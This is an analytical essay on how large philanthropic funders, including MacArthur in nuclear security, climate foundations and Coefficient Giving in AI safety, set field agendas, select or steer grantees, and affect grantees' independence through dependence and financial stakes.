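Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has put more than $10 million into nuclear work since 2018, gives a similar account. It blames foundation staff's traditional environmentalist discomfort with nuclear power, along with risk aversion and worries about reputation. It advocates more nuclear funding, so it has a reason to portray other funders' choices as irrational. But Baker described the same preference from inside one of the largest climate funders.

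The way foundations judged grants may have reinforced it. Pritzker and Nordhaus report that some required staff to estimate the emissions each grant would avoid. That favours work with quick, measurable results, such as an efficiency standard, over support for a reactor design that may not produce electricity for many years. Large foundations also have to give away a lot of money every year, and few groups outside the mainstream environmental movement were big enough to absorb it.

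Funders have since broadened their grants somewhat. ClimateWorks began supporting the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, which Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped* was taking money away from more effective and just solutions. The Hewlett Foundation's 2024 strategy lists advanced nuclear power, carbon capture, hydrogen and direct air capture among the technologies the foundation will continue to support, but that passage does not set a budget for any of them.

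Nuclear power still receives very little climate philanthropy. Founders Pledge estimates that it now gets $10 million to $20 million a year, about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of all climate philanthropy and at most 2.5 per cent of giving for clean electricity. The estimate for 2022–2023 was half as much. Founders Pledge reached these rough figures by guessing how much of their effort a handful of groups devote to nuclear power. The 2.5 per cent figure divides the highest estimate of nuclear funding by the lowest estimate of clean-electricity funding, while dividing the lowest nuclear estimate by the highest clean-electricity estimate gives 0.8 per cent. These figures don't show how much funding has changed since Nisbet's figure of zero, which covered only large foundations' American grants.

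They do, however, make shared beliefs a more likely explanation than concentration. Climate philanthropy now has many more large donors than it did in 2011, and Hewlett's share of foundation giving has probably fallen to about 3 per cent. If a few powerful funders had been keeping nuclear power out, some of the newcomers should have filled the gap, but most have not. Coordination probably helped the older preference last, since funders who hire from the same circles and consult each other are less likely to hear objections to it. But the preference predates *Design to Win*, and foundations outside the alliance had it too.

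A belief that many funders share may also be correct. Nuclear power could deserve a small share of donations if grants for other technologies do more good. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Nuclear power advocacy* argues that climate donors are wrong to promote nuclear power. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, replied that it does not see any single technology as the answer. It puts about a quarter of its portfolio into a strategy covering nuclear power and other clean sources that can run whatever the weather, but only 1 to 2 per cent into grants specifically for nuclear power.

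## Agenda-setting in nuclear security and AI safety

No climate foundation in Nisbet's sample had enough money to keep a subject off the field's agenda by itself. MacArthur in nuclear security and Coefficient Giving in AI safety were better placed to do so, because many groups they turned down had few other funders to approach. A match between their priorities and their grantees' work could still have arisen because the funders steered the grantees, because they chose groups that already shared their priorities, or because something else influenced both.

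### MacArthur's changing priorities

In its early years, the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme focused more on who did the research than on which policy they favoured. George Lopez, a peace researcher who later received a grant, told the foundation that it had looked beyond established academic stars to journalists and activists, including leaders of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which campaigned to halt the arms race.

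Thirty years later the programme was narrower. The MacArthur Foundation's *Enhancing Nuclear Security* (2014) says the foundation focused on keeping highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. It would also support a "limited number" of projects on countries such as Iran and North Korea, or on deeper cuts in nuclear arsenals. The 11 sample grants it listed came to about $11.2 million, three-quarters of which was for training experts at five universities and institutes. Training leaves people freer to choose their own questions than funding them to research a set topic. But MacArthur picked these examples, so they may not be typical of its grants.

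Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* reported that MacArthur then closed its wider peace and security programme and began looking for a "big bet" on nuclear weapons. MacArthur used this term for time-limited programmes meant to bring about transformative change. In December 2015 its board endorsed one called Nuclear Challenges, which aimed to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium worldwide and eliminate existing stockpiles. MacArthur thought the treaties and norms governing nuclear weapons could be stable enough by 2025 for countries to negotiate an agreement by 2030.

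Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of MacArthur's nuclear programme in *Nuclear Challenges*. They worked for ORS Impact, a consulting firm that MacArthur had hired to evaluate the programme. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations, an average of about $440,000 per grant. In September 2017, ten months after Donald Trump won the US presidency, the board endorsed shifting money towards protecting existing treaties and keeping countries talking. Part of a final $30 million for 2021–2023 went to bringing new people into the field and to a research network that would challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attacks.

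### Whether nuclear grantees followed

Much of the evidence suggests that MacArthur selected grantees whose work already fit its strategy. Several grantees told the evaluators that they had known little about the strategy or its goal when they received their grants. MacArthur explained it to them at meetings in September and October 2019, nearly four years after the board had adopted it. Most grantees could not have deliberately rewritten their work to fit a strategy they didn't know, although a programme officer could still have steered a grantee by asking for changes to a proposal without explaining the strategy.

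Some of the grants also came before the strategy. The $100.8 million includes a series that MacArthur staff recommended in 2014 and 2015. Many grantees had campaigned for years against the use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

For example, grantees campaigned against a plant in South Carolina that the US government was building to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. They argued through several presidencies that this was dangerous and that there were safer ways to dispose of the plutonium. By 2014 the projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. The government closed the project in 2018, and officials confirmed to the evaluators that outside groups had influenced the debate. MacArthur did not need to persuade these groups to oppose the plant, at least not in 2015. But it had funded many of its grantees before the Big Bet, so it may have helped form the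 agenda it later selected from.

There are also some signs that funders steered grantees. Emma Belcher, who directed the programme, told the MacArthur Foundation that N Square, a project to bring people from other professions into the nuclear field, had already led long-standing grantees to work with people in technology and marketing. The grantees would probably have been slower to seek out such partners on their own.

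MacArthur also influenced the field through what it did not fund. It assumed that campaigns to raise public awareness would be expensive and might not work, so its strategy included no money for building public support. People the evaluators interviewed thought public pressure would have helped, especially in districts with nuclear facilities. Groups that wanted to organise voters therefore had to find other funders, in a field where MacArthur supplied at least a third of the money.

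After the 2017 change, MacArthur stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan, for which it had made four grants. The best available test of steering would be whether those grantees moved to MacArthur's new priorities, but Gienapp and colleagues did not collect data on the four grants.

The evaluators found that the remaining grants covered so many topics that it was sometimes hard to see how they contributed to a common result. Grantees rarely coordinated closely, partly because they competed for the same few funders and partly because those funders had different requirements. The evaluators recommended explaining the strategy better and aligning grants with it more closely. In effect, they thought the MacArthur Foundation was setting the agenda too weakly to reach its goal. MacArthur warns that the evaluation assessed only this strategy, not the wider field or its grantees'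 work in general. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence about what the field would have done without the money.

### Nonproliferation and disarmament

The charge that funders as a group narrowed the field's aims is harder to test. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and nuclear-armed states promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. In *The Nonproliferation Complex*, Craig and Ruzicka (2013) argue that the organisations working on the treaty kept pressing for nonproliferation but stopped seriously demanding disarmament. Their "complex" includes government agencies, think tanks, university programmes and campaign groups. Governments fund much of it, as do foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Carnegie.

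Their argument starts in the Cold War, when neither superpower would disarm without proof that the other had done so. An organisation that insisted on disarmament would have achieved nothing and might not have survived, so most turned to smaller goals, such as arms control treaties and stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons. By 1995 the Cold War was over and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to expire. Countries without nuclear weapons could have refused to renew it unless the nuclear powers began to disarm.

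Instead, the leading nonproliferation experts gave up that leverage by supporting a permanent extension of the treaty. Craig and Ruzicka think money was an important reason, because without the treaty the organisations would have lost their purpose and probably their funders' support. They argue that people who reject the consensus have since struggled to get funding or political attention. Their examples are Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could make war rarer, and supporters of a world government that would control all nuclear technology.

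Craig and Ruzicka show that the organisations had a financial reason to support the treaty, but not that this reason decided their position. They give no grant totals and name no group that lost funding for demanding disarmament. Their most specific example is a large Ford Foundation grant to the University of Southampton in the early 1980s. John Simpson, a nonproliferation scholar there, recalled that the subject was "singled out for intensive investigation". The quotation does not show whether Ford chose the subject, which would be steering, or whether Simpson and his colleagues did, in which case Ford may only have selected researchers with that interest.

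MacArthur's record only partly fits Craig and Ruzicka's argument. Its 2014 programme focused much more on terrorists than on the nuclear powers' arsenals. But in the 1980s it had supported Freeze activists, and the Big Bet's goal of eliminating all weapons-useable material would have required the nuclear powers to disarm. In practice, the grantees' successes mostly involved material outside nuclear arsenals, such as Japan's civilian plutonium, so a programme with a radical goal still produced modest proposals. MacArthur's later grants for research questioning deterrence are the clearest exception, although it made them years after Craig and Ruzicka's essay appeared.

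### Government policy as the rival explanation

Governments explain the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely better than foundations do. According to Craig and Ruzicka, the organisations lowered their aims because the great powers refused to accept more. They also report that Canada publicly led the campaign for the extension while the great powers privately pressured other countries. The extension would probably have gone through whatever the foundations had funded. In a shorter version of the argument, Craig and Ruzicka write that the complex won generous funding by aligning itself with the nuclear powers' policies. On that account, the funding was more a reward for following governments than a separate cause of the decision.

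MacArthur's priorities also followed events in government:

| Period | MacArthur's nuclear priority | Government policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1984 | Independent research and new disciplines | Cold War arms race |
| 2014 | Keeping weapons material from terrorists | International summits on securing nuclear material, 2010–2016 |
| 2015–2017 | Ending production and eliminating stockpiles | Final summit in 2016 |
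| 2017–2020 | More money for protecting treaties and dialogue | The US abandoned the Iran nuclear deal and two other agreements |
| 2021–2023 | New people, alternatives to deterrence, nuclear power's risks as a climate solution | No close counterpart |

President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, and the summits that followed gave MacArthur and its grantees a reason to work on nuclear material. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees could influence decisions that governments were already considering but usually couldn't put a subject on the political agenda themselves. In one exception, grantees proposed that Congress pay for research into submarine reactors that would not need weapons-grade fuel, and congressional staff confirmed their influence. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, despite resistance from naval officials.

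Government policy therefore better explains the timing of MacArthur's priorities and the field's caution about disarmament. It explains less about which projects within those limits got money. If governments were the whole cause of the caution, groups that received no foundation money should have become equally cautious, but Craig and Ruzicka don't compare them with funded groups.

### How Coefficient Giving finds grants

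Coefficient Giving had a larger share of its field than MacArthur did, and it is now trying to shape that field more directly. Its AI teams respond to proposals, renew and expand existing grants, and create new grantees by identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them.

A funder that responds to proposals can still do a good deal of steering, because it often chooses the subject. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, invited applications on a list of problems with capability evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. It expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Academics, companies and people who wanted to start an organisation could all apply. A second call that spring offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. A list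 of 21 areas gives applicants much more choice than a single topic, but researchers whose ideas fall outside the list may still have reason to change them. Staff also reshape some proposals before approving them.

Renewals are more likely to preserve the existing agenda. The grantee already has staff, a track record and its own views about what to do next, and Coefficient Giving tries to expand the groups that have performed best. But Coefficient Giving's staff can't reconsider every grantee's needs every few months, so a good group may have to wait because nobody has time to investigate it.

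Coefficient Giving has the most influence over a grant when it recruits the founder. Its staff choose the problem, outline an organisation that could address it, look for someone to run it and persuade that person to take the money. A rejected applicant can take a proposal to another funder, but if the staff drop their own idea, it has no other advocate. The new organisation might not have existed without Coefficient Giving, and it starts out dependent on its funding.

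Coefficient Giving's ideas for new organisations have included specialist auditors, a credible scorecard of AI companies, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to AI treaties. It says it recruits founders because it has received no promising applications for most of the projects it wants. The founders also have some influence, since they can refuse, and staff adapt projects to the founders' strengths and opinions.

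This method takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, which has limited its use. Even so, Coefficient Giving's AI governance team closed a call for proposals to make more time for it, and its chief executive made more proactive grantmaking a goal for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding will probably fall in 2026, to 56 per cent on the projection above. Its influence on the agenda may fall by less, or grow, if more of its grants go to organisations it helped to design.

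### Where the technical money went

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written during 2024, uses Coefficient Giving's public grants database to divide its technical grants by subject. It excludes policy grants and classifies the rest mostly by title. Of the $28 million in technical grants made so far that year, 68 per cent, or about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The remaining $9 million or so went to other areas, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and the training of researchers.

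Most of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put the year's spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. Coefficient Giving picked one subject, advertised money for it, and ended up spending most of its technical budget on it. That is good evidence of agenda-setting, although some of the researchers may have wanted to build benchmarks anyway. Governments and AI companies also needed better tests, and the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic soon used some of the new benchmarks.

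Grants for technical work other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent in two years. The projection seems to add about a fifth to the $9 million already awarded when it was made, so one or two large grants at the end of the year could have raised the total considerably.

The database also leaves out most grants that other donors made on Coefficient Giving's advice. The analysis covered only grants labelled as concerning risks from advanced AI, while a separate team funded much of the training of new researchers. That probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and training in 2024, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

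### A late expansion

In an October 2025 article meant to attract other donors, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the growing value of this work and was now catching up. It had already said so in its review of 2024, published in March 2025. Admitting to blind spots could help attract donors, who would be more useful if Coefficient Giving had them, but few funders publicize their mistakes for that reason.

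The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some technical research, but it was too small to make up the difference. It gave about $10 million to all kinds of AI safety work in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's annual grants for technical research outside evaluations had fallen by about $51 million since 2022, based on the 2024 projection. Even if the fund had spent everything on that research, it would have replaced only about a fifth of the lost money. A small independent fund can keep some researchers working and show a larger funder the gaps in its grantmaking, but it can't support a whole area of research that the larger funder neglects.

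Staffing was probably part of the problem. For at least some time after November 2022, Coefficient Giving had only one person who worked mainly on technical research grants. If AI safety had had several large funders, another team might have reviewed the applications that this person had no time to read. Instead, one organisation's difficulty in hiring grantmakers could leave good projects unfunded, even though Good Ventures had plenty of money to give.

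### Limits on what Good Ventures will fund

Good Ventures also shapes the agenda through the grants it declines, such as those to some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient Giving considers some of the declined grants excellent, and says the boundaries of what Good Ventures will fund have shifted gradually. Berger adds that as donors' preferences and restrictions have come to matter more, his team's own recommendations have had less influence on how money is divided between causes.

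On the 2025 estimates, a conservative policy group that Good Ventures would not support had access to little more than a quarter of the philanthropic funding, plus whatever Coefficient Giving's other clients might offer. Those clients could fill only some of the gaps, since donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of the funds that Coefficient Giving raised or directed for all causes in 2024.

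This is selection, because Good Ventures can affect which groups can hire staff without changing any group's views. The effect could be large in AI policy, where conservative legislators may trust a conservative group more than a progressive one with the same proposal. The conservative group needs a different donor rather than better research by Coefficient Giving's staff, who may already think it deserves a grant.

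### How quickly each funder changed course

MacArthur noticed fairly early that politics had turned against its plan. Its board agreed to a change of emphasis 21 months after endorsing the Big Bet, but the programme kept the same methods, countries, problems and expected results. The 2025 target assumed that Americans would elect a president in 2020 who supported arms control, and that the improvement would take that president's whole term.

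The evaluators reported in September 2020, almost five years after the board's decision, that they saw no clear path to either target. Estimated world stocks of highly enriched uranium had fallen only from 1,370 to 1,315 tonnes between 2015 and 2019, while plutonium stocks had risen from 505 to 520 tonnes. Both changes were within the estimates' range of uncertainty. MacArthur used some of the evaluators' ideas in its last $30 million of grants, including work on alternatives to deterrence, but ended the programme instead of setting a new long-term goal.

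Once Coefficient Giving recognised its mistake, it corrected it faster. It admitted the problem and opened a broad call for technical research in spring 2025, a few months after the low point in the grants database. That year it more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and training.

Coefficient Giving also had the easier mistake to fix. It needed to give more money to a kind of research it already supported, while MacArthur would have had to replace a goal that depended on the cooperation of hostile governments. New AI models appeared every few months, so Coefficient Giving's staff had frequent reminders that their priorities might be out of date. Anyone could also check its grants database to see what it was neglecting. MacArthur's staff were working towards a treaty that might not exist until 2030, and a year without progress could mean either that the plan was failing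 or that it needed more time.

The comparison may make Coefficient Giving look better than it should, because the funder hasn't said when its staff first thought that technical research deserved more money. If they already thought so in 2023, when grants outside evaluations were falling, the field waited about two years for them to act.

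## Grantee independence: freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions

A funder that is slow to notice its own mistakes needs grantees who will point them out. *Grantee independence* is a grantee's freedom to choose its questions and publish conclusions its funder dislikes. A grantee can depend on a funder and still be independent, because dependence determines how much harm the funder could do by ending its grants, but not whether it would end them over a disagreement.

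A group can depend entirely on one funder and still be free to reach conclusions that funder dislikes. MacArthur paid for the evaluation of its nuclear programme, and the evaluators reported no clear path to either of the programme's targets. Hewlett and Packard paid for the study that found ClimateWorks had failed to attract other funders. In both cases the funder had asked for an assessment, which makes criticism much safer. Conversely, a group with ten small funders may avoid a subject because all ten would dislike it, or because it can't risk upsetting any of them.

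### How grantees lose independence

A funder applies direct pressure when it asks a grantee to change or drop a piece of work, or stops paying because of it. This usually leaves some trace, such as a contract term, a cancelled grant or a researcher who resigns. Self-censorship happens earlier, when the grantee guesses what the funder would dislike and avoids it. The funder may never find out. Reports that a group decided not to write leave no public record, so most of the evidence comes from people who admit they held back.

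A group can also lose credibility if outsiders think its funder controls it, whether or not it does. In February 2026, 19 state attorneys general asked the US Justice Department to investigate foreign foundations' grants to American climate groups. The Idaho Attorney General's Office wrote that five foreign organisations had given nearly $2 billion to more than 150 groups over the past decade, with the "clear goal" of shutting down oil and gas production.

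Those sums don't show who decided what the groups would say. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office, in *Letter to DOJ re* (2026), noted that the Oak Foundation, which had given $750 million to American groups, only supports organisations that fit its programme areas. Nearly every foundation does the same. This policy is evidence that Oak selects groups it agrees with, not that it tells them what to conclude. But a legislator who suspects that a funder controls a group may still ignore the group's research, which is one reason some policy groups care who their funders are.

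### Nuclear think tanks

Craig and Ruzicka argued that money helped make nuclear experts cautious, but they did not trace the money. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, traced the funding of some of the world's best-known foreign policy think tanks. They started with the top 40 in each of two categories of a University of Pennsylvania ranking, a total of 53 because many were in both. They dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one whose subject was too narrow, leaving 45.

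They then searched each think tank's donor lists and annual reports for donors with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. These were companies that make or maintain the weapons and the 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, including NATO members with no nuclear weapons of their own. Of the think tanks, 58 per cent had taken money from the companies, 91 per cent from the governments, and 56 per cent from both. According to the article, all 45 had taken money from at least one of the two groups, but these percentages imply that 42 had.

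The 91 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because even a small grant from Norway's foreign ministry, or a grant for an unrelated subject, would count. Many think tanks also publish only a range for each donation, or no amount at all, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not calculate how dependent each one was.

But some of the sums were large. In fiscal year 2018, 11 nuclear weapons contractors gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, between $1.6 million and $3.6 million. That is at least nine times the roughly $170,000 a year that MacArthur's nuclear grantees received on average.

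#### What the analysts said

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts in 2020 and 2021 to find out whether the money affected the work. They also interviewed four grant managers, two of whom worked for governments, one for a weapons contractor and one for a foundation.

Direct censorship was rare, but several analysts had seen it. One said that a director had cancelled a research project under pressure from its main funder, which had earlier got an event cancelled. Another had worked at a think tank that closed after its largest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly withdrew its money. The analyst was sure the government was reacting to the think tank's criticism of deterrence.

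Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. One analyst, when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, replied "all the time". The grant managers' accounts fit this. The contractor's manager hoped that grantees would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former manager for a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to refuse future grants.

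The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors gives researchers more freedom. One thought it did. Another said that donors with conflicting interests had forced the think tank to weaken its arguments into a bland consensus. A third, whose employer had close ties to its main funder, felt fairly secure because that funder could not easily withdraw the money. A long grant that is hard to cancel may therefore protect a researcher better than several short ones, at least until it comes up for renewal.

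Interviews with nine people, some of whom other interviewees had suggested, cannot show how common self-censorship is across the field, and Egeland and Pelopidas did not intend the sample to be representative. Analysts with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. But admitting to self-censorship is embarrassing for a researcher, so probably few of the interviewees invented it.

#### Applying the findings to foundations

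Egeland and Pelopidas studied government and corporate donors with a direct interest in nuclear weapons. They left donors who want to abolish the weapons for later research, so their results do not measure MacArthur's or Carnegie's effect on grantees. The one foundation manager they interviewed complained of being "out-gunned and out-funded" by supporters of nuclear weapons.

Grantees probably fear losing the next grant from a foundation just as they do from a contractor. That fear depends on how much the grantee needs the money and how it expects the donor to react, so it can arise even when the donor does not sell missiles. Foundations are less likely to share the contractor's motive, because they do not lose sales when a grantee criticises deterrence, although they may worry about their reputation or about a strategy they have defended to their boards.

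In their summary, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas say that donors' most important influence is deciding who gets paid to write at all. This selection applies to foundations at least as much as to companies, and it can narrow a field even if every analyst in it writes what they believe.

### The Energy Foundation's grantees

In climate, the best-known accusation of direct pressure concerns the Energy Foundation in the 1990s. The journalist Mark Dowie reported that it sided with industry on deregulating electricity companies and gave little weight to the concerns of activist and consumer groups. As Nisbet retells it, the foundation allegedly kept its grantees on a "short lease", warning that it might stop funding those who questioned its objectives. Such a warning would have been hard to ignore because the Energy Foundation's staff chose grantees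 for several large foundations at once.

Delfin and Tang found that foundations also funded local activists, which counters the complaint that funders only backed polite insiders. Their finding doesn't address Dowie's complaint, because a foundation can fund a local activist group and still threaten it.

Their survey of grantees comes closer. Most said that foundation money had helped them, and if threats had been routine, more would probably have complained. But the survey asked about the overall effects of funding, which can be good even if a group has once dropped a report to keep its grant. It would also tend to miss groups that had closed after losing a funder. Dowie's account and the survey can both be right if a few critics of deregulation had trouble but most grantees did not.

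At least one grantee felt free to criticise another in public. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pro-environment group gave grant to conservative nonprofit*, the Energy Foundation had given money to the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, which had also received Energy Foundation grants, told the Center that the Forum was "not dedicated to clean energy". Criticising another grantee is safer than criticising the funder, but Holman's comment also made the Energy Foundation's judgement look poor.

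Independent evidence on foundations is scarce partly because foundations pay many of the people who might collect it. Nisbet points out that foundations are major funders of academic research and the main supporters of nonprofit journalism, so scholars and reporters have reason to be cautious about criticising them.

### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' plans to cut emissions are in line with the Paris Agreement. The Bezos Earth Fund gave it $18 million in 2021. By 2024 the Earth Fund and the Ikea Foundation were supplying 61 per cent of its funding, according to Weston, in *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group*.

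The dispute was over carbon offsets, which let a company pay for emission cuts elsewhere, for instance by protecting a forest, and count them against its own emissions. In April 2024 SBTi's board announced a decision to extend the use of offsets to "Scope 3" emissions, those of a company's suppliers and customers. Sustainability Magazine (2024) quotes the announcement and a reply from the conservation group WWF, one of SBTi's founders, which said that offsets cannot replace real cuts.

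The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* (2024) reported complaints from staff and technical advisers that the board had not consulted them. Dozens of staff called for the resignation of the chief executive, Luiz Fernando do Amaral, and of board members including Iván Duque, who held an Earth Fund fellowship. Amaral said that he regretted the confusion and that no rules had changed yet.

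A month before the announcement, the Earth Fund held a two-day meeting in London whose agenda included companies' use of offsets, and invited leading figures from the offset industry. Juliette de Grandpré, a member of SBTi's technical advisory group, said it was "hard not to see a link" between the meeting and the board's decision. The Earth Fund had also given at least $45 million to carbon market projects, about 2 per cent of its grants up to then.

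The Earth Fund denied any part in the announcement. Andrew Steer, its chief executive, said the standard-setters it funded made their own decisions. The fund also said that the London meeting was unrelated and that some of SBTi's board members had supported carbon markets before then. If so, the fund may have supported people who already agreed with it, without needing to persuade anyone. The timing of the meeting is weak evidence of pressure, and nobody has published an instruction or a threat.

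There is better evidence of self-censorship. Some of the researchers and charity staff who criticised the Earth Fund would not let The Guardian name them because they feared for their own funding. They worked in various parts of the climate and conservation field, so the fear was not confined to SBTi. Their fear does not show that the Earth Fund had ever punished a critic, but people can censor themselves without having seen a critic punished.

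Fear evidently did not stop SBTi's staff from revolting. They relied on the same funders as the board but behaved very differently. A grantee's independence may therefore depend on who within it makes the decisions, and on whether technical staff can object before the board publishes something in their name.

The Earth Fund's grant ended soon afterwards. Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* relayed a Financial Times report that the Earth Fund had halted its support after staff complained about the Earth Fund's influence. Both the Earth Fund and SBTi told Weston that a three-year commitment had expired as agreed, and that the Earth Fund had not made a final decision on future support. If the first account is right, the Earth Fund could have ended the grant to punish SBTi, or to stop the accusations by leaving.

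SBTi's final standard, published in June 2026, recognises companies that buy high-quality credits in addition to cutting emissions, and SBTi plans to require action of that kind from 2035. But the standard does not let companies offset emissions within their supply chains, according to Carbon Pulse's *SBTi unveils new Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026). Critics of offsets therefore won the main argument, though sellers of credits may gain a large new market. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) still criticises the standard as so flexible that ambitious targets may be hard to tell from minimal ones. The Earth Fund's grant had ended more than a year before the standard was published, so the outcome is weak evidence of how free SBTi was while it depended on that money.

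### Coefficient Giving's grantees

Most of the evidence from AI safety is about organisations anticipating a funder's reaction. One adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The adviser has a reason to stress the problem, since they also run a fund and want new donors to create rivals to Coefficient Giving. Any sensible organisation considers how its largest funder will react, and it may then go ahead anyway. The meetings would be evidence of lost independence if groups dropped good ideas after asking, but the adviser does not say this happened.

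Grantees may find it hard to guess what Good Ventures will fund, because its limits have shifted over time. A group that is unsure of the limits may stay well inside them. Publishing clear limits would reduce this caution but would anger some groups.

Some grantees have openly disagreed with Coefficient Giving. In 2020 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a two-year grant of $7.7 million. In December 2021, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long attack on one of the funder's main research reports, which compared computers with brains to forecast when AI would transform the world. The funder had based some of its strategy on that forecast. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive, replied publicly the same month. A new group with one grant and no reputation would take a bigger risk by publishing such criticism, because MIRI had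 other donors and Yudkowsky was already well known.

More recently, Dustin Moskovitz backed Oliver Habryka's funding platform despite Habryka's public criticism of donors' advisers. This is only mild evidence of tolerance for criticism, because Habryka did not name the advisers.

### Funders with a stake in the findings

The usual advice to a grantee that wants to stay independent is to find more funders. That may not help if the new funders have a financial stake in the grantee's findings and the old one does not. A funder has a financial stake in a finding if it or its donors would gain or lose money when people believe the finding.

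Suppose a group that gets 80 per cent of its income from one foundation is about to publish a finding. The foundation has no stake in the result, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it will withdraw its funding because of the finding. The group's expected loss is 0.02 × 80, or 1.6 per cent of its income. A second group gets 20 per cent of its income from each of five companies that the finding would hurt, and each company has a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing. Its expected loss is 5 × 0.3 × 20, or 30 per cent. The second group depends less on any one funder, but its expected loss from publishing is much larger.

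The result changes if only one of the five funders has a stake and the others would not react. The second group's expected loss is then 0.3 × 20, or 6 per cent, and it can lose at most a fifth of its income. The first group's expected loss is still smaller, but in the worst case it loses 80 per cent of its income and probably closes. A cautious director might therefore censor more at the first group than at the second. A single funder without a stake is clearly safer than several funders who share a stake, but not clearly safer than several funders of whom only some have one.

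#### MacArthur and the arms contractors

The nuclear field fits the first comparison fairly well. One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas in an interview that nobody would find funding "for questioning nuclear deterrence". But MacArthur was about to fund such work as part of its last $30 million of grants. A weapons contractor would have been unlikely to fund it, since its success could have reduced the contractor's sales.

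MacArthur was not neutral, however, because it wanted to eliminate weapons-usable material. There is no good evidence of how it would have treated a grantee who concluded that more countries should have nuclear weapons. A foundation has an interest in findings that support its mission, even if it makes no money from them. But MacArthur's board, unlike a missile company's, could change its mind about deterrence without losing revenue.

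The Bezos Earth Fund is a harder case. It is a charity, but Jeff Bezos made his fortune from Amazon, which has a very large supply chain. GRAIN, an advocacy group that opposes carbon offsets, writes that SBTi had dropped Amazon for failing to meet its requirements, and that Steer repeatedly argued for letting companies offset half of their supply-chain emissions. Such a rule could have saved Amazon money. The Earth Fund says it has no conflict of interest, and Steer had already promoted carbon credits at the World Bank. His views may have had nothing to do with Amazon, but when a funder's opinion matches its founder's interests, a grantee cannot easily tell whether the opinion is sincere.

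#### AI companies' shares

The OpenAI Foundation holds about $167 billion of OpenAI, the largest financial stake of any AI safety funder. If a grantee's report lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion it planned to give to all causes in 2026. Because the foundation also controls OpenAI, it could use a critical report to make the company safer, which an unconnected donor could not do, but a grantee studying OpenAI's models would still know how much its funder stood to lose.

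Donors who work or used to work at Anthropic have a similar interest for as long as they keep their shares. Selling them all and buying a broad mix of investments would remove most of that interest, but many of these donors may not be able to sell until Anthropic goes public.

Coefficient Giving's main donors have such interests too. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He also co-founded Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, builds AI models, so any Meta shares he still holds would be a second interest. If his gains from Anthropic go to charity, they won't make him richer, but his foundation will have more to give. An important difference from the OpenAI Foundation is that Moskovitz's fortune predates Anthropic, so Good Ventures could continue without the company.

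Other AI safety funders have invested in Anthropic too. Anthropic's announcement of the 2021 round named Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as lead investor. It also named Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Together with Coefficient Giving, these funders gave about $475 million of the estimated $554 million that AI safety received in 2025, or 86 per cent. Some of the investors may have since sold their shares, but a group that turned to these three because it worried about Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic would still have been relying on funders who had invested in the company.

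How much a donor's financial stake matters depends on the finding. The table shows whether each donor would gain or lose financially if people believed the finding and acted on it.

| Finding | OpenAI Foundation | Donors with Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest model is unsafe | Loses | May gain |
| Anthropic's newest model is unsafe | May gain | Lose |
| Governments should stop companies from training larger models | Loses | Lose |
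| Current safety methods work well | Gains | Gain |

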